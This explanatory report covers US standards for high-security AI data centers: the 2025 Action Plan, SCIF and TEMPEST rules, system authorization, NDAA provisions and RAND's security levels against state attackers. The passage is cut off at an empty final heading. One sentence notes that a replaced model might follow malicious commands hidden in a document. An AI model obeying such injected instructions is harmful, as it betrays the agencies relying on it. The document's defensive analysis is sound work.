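# High-security data center standards for military and intelligence AI

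## What the 2025 plan asks for, and the terms needed to read it

High-security AI data centers are facilities where the US military and intelligence agencies could run artificial intelligence on secret information, behind defenses meant to withstand the strongest foreign intelligence services. The term comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, on subjects from power lines to deepfakes. The passage on high-security data centers is about 110 words long and consists of two sentences of reasoning and two recommended actions. Understanding it requires some terms from AI engineering and government secrecy.

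### AI terms and classification levels

A data center is a building, or a dedicated space within one, that houses servers and storage used remotely. President Biden's executive order of January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defined an AI data center as one "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI." In practice, such a building is unusually dense with equipment. It holds thousands of specialized chips, connected closely enough to work on one calculation together, along with the power and cooling they need. On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order to speed up permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers facilities that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, roughly the average consumption of 80,000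 American homes, for AI training, inference and related work.

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers. The Biden order calls each number a model weight, "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine" its outputs. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips without repeating the work that produced it.

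Developers produce weights in stages of very different size. In pretraining, they start with random numbers as the weights and adjust them repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text in a collection of documents. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion of these fragments, called tokens, using over 16,000 chips at once. Such runs last weeks or months, and the chips exchange results constantly. The text is mostly public or licensed, and none of it needs to be secret. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now seldom publish token or chip counts.

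Post-training further changes the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning a model on several thousand documents, such as an agency's classified reports, can take hours on a single server. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well, can occupy a leading developer's clusters for weeks. Its share of total computing has grown since 2024.

Inference means running a finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the only new data are the user's question and any documents that come with it. A reply usually takes seconds, though a task given to an AI agent may take hours. A compressed copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model fits on one server with eight chips, so an agency can begin inference in a single secure room, which is too small for pretraining a frontier model. Serving thousands of users requires many copies running at once for as long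 as the service lasts, so the size of the facility depends on demand. Over a model's working life, inference can use more computing than training did.

Government officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Much intelligence is also sensitive compartmented information, which carries extra restrictions to protect sources and methods. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each compartment. The same levels apply to computer systems, so a network approved for Secret material may not hold Top Secret files.

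### The passage on high-security data centers

The White House reasoned that agencies will probably use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, because AI systems are already well suited to processing raw intelligence data and future systems could do vastly more. Raw intelligence is material that analysts have not yet sifted, such as intercepted calls or satellite images, and agencies collect far more of it than people can review. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives no other reason. The stated reason concerns the sensitivity of the data that would go into the models, not the risk that someone could steal the models themselves.

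The plan then says that the data centers "where these models are deployed" must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." This is the only "must" in the passage, and it defines the required security by the attacker to be resisted, without listing specific measures such as locks, walls or encryption methods. Deploying a model normally means putting it into service, which suggests the facilities are for inference, though readers dispute whether they would also train models.

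The plan then recommends creating new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and gives the lead to four bodies:

- the Defense Department, which the administration now also calls the Department of War;
- the intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA);
- the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy;
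- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, together with its AI center.

In July 2025 that center was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to an October 2026 press release (NSA, 2026). The new name reflects a wider change in official language. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Federal documents from late 2026 may therefore use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI systems.

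The plan calls for industry to collaborate on the standards, along with federally funded research and development centers "as appropriate." In practice, industry would mean cloud companies, chip makers and AI developers. The centers are research organizations outside the government that work for its agencies under long-term sponsorship. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organization, runs several.

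The remaining recommendation is to "advance agency adoption of classified compute environments" that can support AI work securely and at scale. A classified compute environment is any computing system approved to hold classified data, whether an agency's own servers or a section of a company's cloud reserved for government customers. No agency has the lead on this recommendation. Agencies could buy capacity in existing systems now, without waiting for the new standards.

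The passage contains no deadline, budget or site, and neither of its recommendations calls for building anything, although its heading begins with the word "Build." It does not define "high-security," so the only measure of success is the kind of attacker a facility should withstand, and an engineer cannot test a building against that until someone specifies what such an attacker can do. It also leaves open how many facilities there would be, who would own them and what classification levels they would handle. Four bodies share the lead without a chair, so it is unclear who would settle a disagreement. This could matter because NIST mostly publishes its drafts for open comment, while the military and intelligence agencies set many of their own rules in private.

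### The plan's legal force

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* is "not a formally binding document," the law firm Latham & Watkins advised, and offers actions for agencies to consider. An agency could therefore ignore the passage without breaking any rule. The administration calls the plan a "roadmap" on its web page.

In January 2025 Trump signed an order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, that gave senior advisers 180 days to submit an action plan on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the work, which took in more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The order required a plan but did not give that plan the force of an order. The three executive orders that Trump signed alongside the plan do direct agencies, but they cover other subjects: political bias in the AI models that agencies buy,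 permits for data centers, and exports.

Eleven months later, the White House followed with a stronger document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, 2026. Such a memorandum gives instructions to the officials it addresses, who here include the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the CIA. They do not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains NIST. The memorandum requires White House officials to write a government-wide roadmap for access to advanced computing that covers the commissioning of high-security AI computing facilities. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives the deadline as 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives it as 120 and identifies the responsible officials as the president's science adviser and the budget director. The deadline therefore fell in early September or early October 2026.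 Officials are now under orders to plan for these facilities, which they were not in 2025, although a roadmap comes well before a construction contract.

The Wilson Center's audit found that by August 27, 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources. They counted NIST's first draft on security in AI data centers as a partial output. An audit of public records is a poor way to measure progress on high-security data centers, since agencies could write standards or equip classified facilities without announcing it.

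### The January 2025 order and its revocation

Six months before the plan, the Biden administration had taken a different approach to the security of AI data centers. Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to identify, if possible, at least three sites on federal land by the end of February. Private companies would lease the sites and build frontier AI data centers, which the order defines as those able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art. The companies would own the facilities, pay all the costs and supply enough new clean power to run them. Construction was to start by January 1, 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027.

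The order had the dates, sites and definitions that the Action Plan's passage lacks. It was clearly about training, since applicants had to submit a plan for the frontier training they proposed to do. Leases would require companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that protected facilities, equipment and data "including AI model weights." The Secretary of Commerce was to identify suitable standards through NIST and its AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), in consultation with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The institute was also to develop security guidelines for frontier training and operation. In return for the land, companies would have to offer the government access to their models for national security work on terms no worse than market rates.

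Trump revoked all of this on July 23, 2025, in one sentence of the permitting order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the earlier order would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements," a stated reason unrelated to security. Federal land can still be leased for data centers, though in a new form. The Energy Department had already named 16 potential sites in April 2025 and later chose four for a first round, the Wilson Center reports, and the new order lets the Secretary of Defense lease land on military bases for qualifying projects. The permitting order drops the clause on model weights and sets no security standards for data centers in its place.

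### Protecting secrets and protecting the model

The Biden order and the Action Plan's passage both call for secure AI data centers, but the Action Plan's passage is about protecting the data a model handles, while the Biden order's clause on weights was meant to protect the model itself. If an intelligence agency runs a model that anyone can download on intercepted messages classified Top Secret, a spy gains nothing by copying the weights, and the agency has to protect the messages and the model's answers. If a company on leased federal land has trained a frontier model on public text and has not released it, the building holds no government secrets, but a rival state that stole the weights would get for free a system that may have cost billions of dollars to make.

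The plan addresses the second danger under a separate heading, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations," where it recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies help American developers guard against hackers and insiders. That passage is in the part of the plan about innovation, while the passage on high-security data centers is in the part about infrastructure, and neither refers to the other. The two aims are closer together in NSPM-11. The facilities are meant "to run future AI systems at scale," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), and the same memorandum has agencies guard frontier models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

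Fine-tuning can merge the two problems. Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data and can reproduce them later, so the weights of a model that an agency has trained on classified reports may contain secrets. Even a model that began as a free download then needs the same protection as the reports, because a thief who copied it could also get the agency's information.

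## The rules that already govern buildings and computers for classified work

The existing rules for classified work mostly prescribe specific measures, such as walls, locks and background checks, and the threat assessments behind them are often secret. The Action Plan, by contrast, specifies the attacker that a facility must withstand but not the measures. An agency that wants to run AI on Top Secret material has to satisfy two sets of rules, because one official accredits the room and another authorizes the computers inside it.

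### How a room becomes a SCIF

US agencies may process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. This rule comes from Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). A SCIF can be one room or an entire building. The head of an intelligence agency, or an accrediting official the head appoints, must approve the space before anyone uses it for this material.

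The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), a companion document, gives the dimensions and materials. The perimeter consists of the walls, floor, ceiling, doors, windows and every opening for a duct, pipe or cable. Walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can crawl under a raised floor or over hanging ceiling tiles. The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-absorbing fill and a bead of sealant at top and bottom to keep conversations from being heard outside. Air ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches generally need steel bars or a grille. A SCIF has one main door with an approved combination lock, and every door in the perimeter has an alarm.

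How much further protection a SCIF needs depends on how it stores classified material when staff leave. Staff lock papers and drives in approved safes in a closed-storage SCIF, but leave them out in an open-storage one. A data hall must either qualify as open storage or be staffed around the clock, because servers hold their data in the racks overnight. For open storage, builders normally reinforce the wall with steel mesh or plywood, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. If the SCIF is inside another layer of protection, such as a military base with its own response force, the standard wall is enough and guards have 15 minutes.

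An intruder with power tools can soon cut through plasterboard, so the design relies on sensors to detect the break-in and on guards to arrive in time. Agencies that want a stronger barrier can build a vault with at least eight inches of reinforced concrete on all sides.

A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the accrediting official must approve before the agency awards a contract. US companies should do the construction with US citizens, though they may also employ permanent residents. The accrediting official must arrange extra safeguards for anyone else.

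An agency needs a waiver to exceed the uniform SCIF requirements as well as to fall short of them. The Intelligence Community directive is meant to let agencies use each other's SCIFs without imposing new requirements, and a facility built to its own tougher standard undermines that. Only the agency head or one named senior official, who cannot also be the accrediting official, can grant a waiver, and it must be based on a documented mission need. A data center designed to go well beyond the SCIF rules would therefore need a waiver at each site unless the intelligence community changed the rules.

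### TEMPEST and protected cables

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and passes small electrical disturbances into nearby wires and pipes. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone found that their encryption machine for the US Army leaked this way. From a building across the street, about 80 feet away, they recovered roughly three quarters of the text it was processing. The government's rules against this kind of spying are code-named TEMPEST, and many of their technical limits are classified.

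A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends countermeasures. Builders may have to add a layer of foil inside the walls, treat the windows, or ground the metal pipes that cross the perimeter. They can also interrupt a pipe with a dielectric break, a section of nonconducting material. The specialist considers how far signals must travel to reach a place where a spy could set up a receiver. A hall beside a public road may need far more shielding than the same hall in the middle of a large base.

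When an agency sends classified data by cable outside a SCIF, through space with weaker controls, it must either encrypt the traffic with NSA-approved equipment or enclose the cable in a protected distribution system. This is typically a hardened, sealed conduit that staff inspect on a schedule or that sets off an alarm if someone tampers with it. Either option is manageable for an office network. In a training cluster, however, a single accelerator (a specialized AI chip) may exchange 400 gigabits per second or more with the others, so an agency that split one cluster between two buildings would need a very large number of encryption devices or a heavily guarded conduit. It is simpler to keep the whole cluster inside one perimeter.

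### How a computer system gets permission to run

The computers fall under different rules, which begin with the legal category of national security systems. Federal law puts a system in that category if it serves intelligence activities, military command, weapons or similar missions, or if it handles classified information. The law excludes systems used for routine administration, such as payroll, if the information is unclassified.

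Security staff then choose safeguards from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of more than a thousand controls and refinements. A control is a general requirement, such as supervising maintenance workers, testing changes before installing them, or checking that software has not been altered. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, adapts the catalog to classified and military systems. Staff rate the damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high, which gives 27 possible combinations, and each rating helps determine which controls apply. A system that analyzes intercepted messages might rate high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Overlays then add or remove controls for particular situations, and one overlay covers classified information in general.

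Commercial clouds for the military go through an additional sorting. The Defense Department uses four impact levels:

- Level 2 is for information that is public or of low sensitivity.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.
- Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

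The department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbors years ago. Top Secret material lies outside the scale, so a company whose cloud has reached level 6 still has to go through the intelligence agencies' own process to host it.

Independent assessors test whether the controls work. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an authorization to operate, usually for a limited period or on condition of continuous monitoring. The official can accept known weaknesses, so the authorization does not certify that the system is secure. The process often takes many months, and Congress has tried to shorten it. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the military's chief information officers to set up an "expedited review process" for authorizing hardware and software, according to AFCEA, a defense communications association.

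Before an agency grants someone a clearance, investigators check the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct. Top Secret investigations go deeper than those for Secret. Cleared staff remain under continuous vetting. A company that does classified work also needs its own clearance, which involves a review of foreign ownership and influence. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who cannot ordinarily hold a clearance.

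### An example: a liquid-cooled hall for Top Secret work

Suppose an agency wants to accredit a hall of 100 racks for Top Secret compartmented work. Each rack has 72 accelerators and draws about 120 kilowatts, like the liquid-cooled racks Nvidia brought to market around the start of 2025. The hall contains 7,200 accelerators and needs about 12 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. It is on a guarded military base, so the standard wall and the 15-minute response time apply.

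**Power.** The National Counterintelligence and Security Center specifications recommend that electrical lines enter a SCIF at a single point, so inspectors have one place to watch and filter. Data centers usually bring in power by two separate routes so that one failure does not stop work. Because the specifications use the word "should," the accrediting official has some room to accept a second entry. Any filters that keep signals off the lines would have to carry the full 12 megawatts. Engineers could ease this by placing transformers and backup batteries inside the perimeter and bringing in fewer lines at higher voltage, but the electricians who service that equipment would then need clearances or escorts.

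Inside the hall, a closed loop of treated water absorbs heat from the chips and transfers it to a second loop, which carries it to outdoor cooling equipment. If the heat exchangers are in the hall, only the second loop crosses the perimeter. Removing 12 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 290 liters per second. At a typical speed of two meters per second, that flow requires supply and return pipes each about 17 inches across.

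Each opening would measure more than 220 square inches, over twice the size at which an air duct needs bars. The specifications have no matching rule for large water pipes. The agency could divide the flow among three smaller pipes in each direction, but the same document calls for keeping openings to a minimum. Metal pipes may also need dielectric breaks or grounding. All of this is possible, but the accrediting official would have to judge large pipes by rules meant for ventilation.

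Attackers could also target the controllers of the pumps and valves. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that foreign adversaries may attack cooling systems and building-management software as well as servers. As an example of the physical effects, it cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away stock. The firm advises developers to trace where power, cooling and control equipment comes from, including who writes and updates its software. An attacker who stopped the pumps could shut down the hall without entering it or learning any secrets. The SCIF rules are mainly about disclosure, so the agency would have to address this risk through the computer controls for integrity and availability, treating the cooling plant as part of the system.

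**Maintenance staff.** Large clusters break often. While training the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 accelerators, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. At the same rate per accelerator, the hall would have three or four interruptions a day, although technicians can clear some of them remotely. A technician with the right clearance can enter and swap a part. A technician without it needs an escort, and staff must first make sure that no classified information is in view. Drives that have held Top Secret data cannot go back to the manufacturer, and other failed parts may have to stay as well, so the manufacturer may never learn why they failed.

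The hall will also need rebuilding sooner than an office would, because AI operators replace their chips every few years and a new generation can require different pipes and power equipment. The specifications require barriers between construction workers and any classified work that continues during a renovation. Changes to the perimeter may require the agency to return to the accrediting official.

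AI software changes constantly, including the drivers, the programs that spread a calculation over many chips, and the models themselves. A commercial operator can download an update the day it is released. In a classified hall, staff would download it on an unclassified machine, scan it, and move it across on approved media or through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. They would then test the update and document its effect on security. These checks protect against tampered updates, which would be a good way to attack a hall with no internet connection, but they also leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

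Replacing a model is harder to fit into this process. The new weights have the same format as the old ones and contain none of the instructions that a malware scanner looks for, but the new model can still behave differently, for example by following malicious commands hidden in a document. The catalog requires staff to analyze the effects of a change before making it, but gives them no test for whether a model is safe to install.

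The hall would probably be approved in the end, because accrediting and authorizing officials have wide discretion and agencies already operate classified data centers. But each official would decide case by case how to handle the pipes, the power entries and the model updates, and two agencies could reach different decisions.

### Who can make a new standard binding

A standard for high-security AI data centers could settle such questions once. NIST will probably be its most visible author, since it publishes its drafts, but it has the least power over classified systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's first draft on the subject, repeats the legal rule that NIST's standards and guidelines do not apply to national security systems without the express approval of the officials who have policy authority over those systems. Those officials work in several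 different organizations.

| Organization | What it controls | How it could bind an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Standards for federal systems that are not national security systems | Only through other bodies that adopt its text |
| Committee on National Security Systems | Policies and instructions for all national security systems, including CNSSI 1253 | A new instruction, or an overlay for AI systems |
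| NSA | Approval of encryption for classified data, and technical direction on securing national security systems | Approval or refusal of equipment, and directives to agencies |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Directive 705, the SCIF specifications, and the intelligence agencies' rules for authorizing computers | A revision of the specifications, or a new directive |
| Defense Department | Its own networks, cloud impact levels, construction criteria and contract terms | A new impact level, building criteria, or a contract clause |

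NIST's control catalog binds the agencies that run national security systems because the Committee on National Security Systems, which the Defense Department's chief information officer chairs, directed them to use it through CNSSI 1253. The committee could do the same with a future NIST guideline on AI data centers. It could also adopt a draft from outside government, such as the SL5 draft standard discussed later in this report, which builds on the same catalog. Until the committee or another body requires agencies to follow it, a NIST guideline is only advisory for a Top Secret data hall.

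The building rules may be the easiest to change. Under the Intelligence Community's *ICS 705-1*, an ODNI official continually reviews and updates the SCIF specifications in consultation with the intelligence agencies. Adding a chapter on data halls would not require action by Congress or the president, and because it would change the uniform requirements, agencies would no longer need waivers to follow it. The Defense Department also has its own documents to revise. A presentation by the Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022), lists several that apply to SCIF projects, including criteria from 2013 that the department was still updating nine years later.

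All these powers apply only to government systems or classified information, and a company's unreleased frontier model is usually neither. The president's classification order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A developer that trains a model on public text in its own building therefore has no duty to follow Directive 705 or CNSSI 1253, however valuable the weights are. To protect such a model, the government has to rely on contracts, voluntary agreements, or new law.

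### Orders from Congress and the president

Congress chose to regulate through contracts in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the act's title on cyberspace has a subtitle on AI, with two sections on security.

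Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for AI "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" (quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, 2025). The framework applies to AI that the Pentagon acquires, according to *CMMC for AI*, by the Crowell & Moring lawyer Ferraro. CMMC is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires defense contractors to show that they protect sensitive unclassified information. Section 1513 covers model weights as well as source code and training data, so a developer that sells to the military could have to protect its model even in an unclassified building. The department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits and work with industry and universities, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). That leaves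 open how demanding the framework will be, and it does not cover developers that do not sell to the Pentagon.

Section 1512 gave the secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to write a security policy for AI systems across the department, and required a report to Congress by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It governs how the Pentagon secures AI in use, while the other section governs what the Pentagon buys. A standard for high-security data centers could fit under either.

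The bill for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress at the start of December 2026. A House Armed Services subcommittee's proposals included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. That framework could affect how operators replace a model in a classified hall, if the final law keeps it and it covers classified systems. The subcommittee reused the section numbers 1512 and 1513 for new subjects, so references to either section need a year.

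President Trump also gave orders to the bodies that control classified systems. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems and told the Secretary of War to do the same for his department. Both were to take "appropriate and expeditious action," which lets them choose the measures. The order does not mention standards for data centers, but it created a clearinghouse, with the NSA among its organizers, to find software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. This could help a classified data hall if its staff can bring the fixes inside quickly.

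The same order gives the NSA a larger role in judging frontier models. Its director, advised by other agencies, uses a classified testing process to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Government access must include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats, so testers must guard the model itself, but the order does not specify what kind of building they should test it in.

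### The change to "super intelligence"

Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, that requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The official reason is that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. In a speech to the United Nations a week earlier, Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

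The July draft by Guo and Tomlinson still used the name CAISI for NIST's AI center. NIST edited its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the September order. The center had become CAISSI by October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name. By October 20, the NSA was calling its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. Given the timing, the order is the obvious cause of both changes. Neither center gained any legal power over classified systems from its new name.

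A change in who manages the NIST center may matter more. Reuters, citing a report in The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the center. Closer White House control could make it easier for CAISSI to coordinate with the defense and intelligence agencies, though it would still need their approval before a guideline applied to their classified systems.

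Some agencies still write "AI" instead of the new term, "superintelligence," Giella (2026) reported on December 6 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. In the order, it means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

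## How strong an attacker the facility must withstand

The Action Plan does not specify what its "most determined and capable" state attackers can do. A year earlier, the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated the staff, money and time available to attackers of different strengths. It sorted attacks on AI developers into five classes and described a matching level of defense for each, SL1 to SL5. AI researchers and standards writers have since adopted the levels as shorthand.

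### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the staff, duration, budget and starting advantages of a single operation. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Starting advantages | Defense level |
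|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
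| OC4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | SL5 |

The experts in the top class of attacker include hackers, spies and burglars, and their skills are years ahead of what is publicly known. Their government gives them legal cover and can intercept communications for them.

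The scale rates individual operations, so the same country can appear in both of the top two classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A data center therefore faces an OC5 attack only if a major power decides its contents are worth an exceptional effort.

To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' equipment and storming the building. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the first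 three classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against these methods.

The levels are cumulative, and their cost rises steeply. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than the others. A system at any of the lower four levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, so even a facility that met every SL5 requirement could have its model stolen.

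The staff numbers in the definitions may already understate what small groups can do. RAND cautioned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. In May 2025, Thiergart pointed out in *Security* that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which experts had considered a fairly high bar for AI. If AI does part of the work, ten people may be able to run an operation that once took 100. Defenses designed for criminals would then face the kind of attacks that RAND associated with states.

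### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Many of the SL5 measures would first have to be developed, probably with help from the national security community.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL5 list is a compromise between these views, and RAND said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No official certifies buildings as SL5 the way officials accredit SCIFs.

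In 2025 Nevo, the report's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that there was still no facility or security plan that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo proposed that the Defense or Energy Department start with small pilot facilities for inference but not pretraining, and later build full-scale ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

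AI companies were well short of that level. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Both ratings are outside estimates, because developers do not publish enough about their defenses for anyone to check. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

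In August 2026, RAND became more optimistic about facilities that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that operators can now build such facilities to SL5 with proven technologies. This is compatible with the 2024 verdict because the earlier report considered how to protect weights during training, research and public service over the internet, all of which require many people or connections. The new design gives up most of that flexibility by fixing the software and limiting connections and physical access. It is still a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step. Nobody has announced a comparable solution for frontier training.

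### Security levels and classification levels

A Top Secret accreditation determines what information people may bring into a space, while a security level is a judgment about which attackers could steal a model's weights from it. The two overlap, since RAND's SL5 list includes protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret compartmented information, but that is one item among many. The *SL5 Control Catalog* likewise starts from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers data up to Secret, then changes the selection of controls and adds new ones.

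An intelligence agency might run a company's unreleased model in a SCIF full of commercial accelerators. The SCIF has approved walls, alarms and cleared staff, so it may hold Top Secret files. But neither its accreditation nor the computers' authorization requires all the measures RAND recommends for protecting model weights. At SL3, for example, even authorized staff should reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4, hardware should limit how fast data can leave. RAND warns that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere, so the SCIF could have SL5-grade guards and still rate below SL3.

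Retrofitting such a hall might not be enough for the top level. Comer and Young (2026) found in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to a general-purpose facility "has limited upside," and they favor a custom design. A history of handling secrets does not guarantee success against states either. RAND's examples of severely breached organizations include several US intelligence agencies.

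The limit on outgoing data can help protect model weights but does little to protect secret documents. Suppose hardware lets no more than 100 kilobytes per second leave the hall. Copying the largest Llama 3.1 model, at 810 gigabytes, would take about 94 days, which gives staff time to notice. A ten-page intelligence report of 30 kilobytes would get out in 0.3 seconds, so the agency also has to control who can read and send each document. RAND's experts disagreed about how well such limits work even for weights.

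A private laboratory that meets every SL4 requirement and holds no government secrets may be a much safer place for a frontier model than the SCIF. Yet nobody is allowed to bring a Secret document into it, because the government has neither accredited the room nor cleared the company. Many of its staff would be ineligible for clearances because they are foreign citizens, and Thiergart also considers the process too slow for the industry.

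Signal leaks are another likely gap for private sites. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data center standards rarely require enough protection against them outside classified settings. A laboratory at SL4 would have some protection, because RAND requires it to shield stored weights from the simplest TEMPEST attacks. But an official would still have to inspect the site against the government's own limits before the laboratory could handle classified information there.

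A security level also applies to a particular asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques developers use to make better models. These can leak in conversation, while IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that weights are far too large to memorize. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2. Anyone who calls a building "SL4" should therefore specify which assets are protected at that level.

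### Whether the plan means SL5

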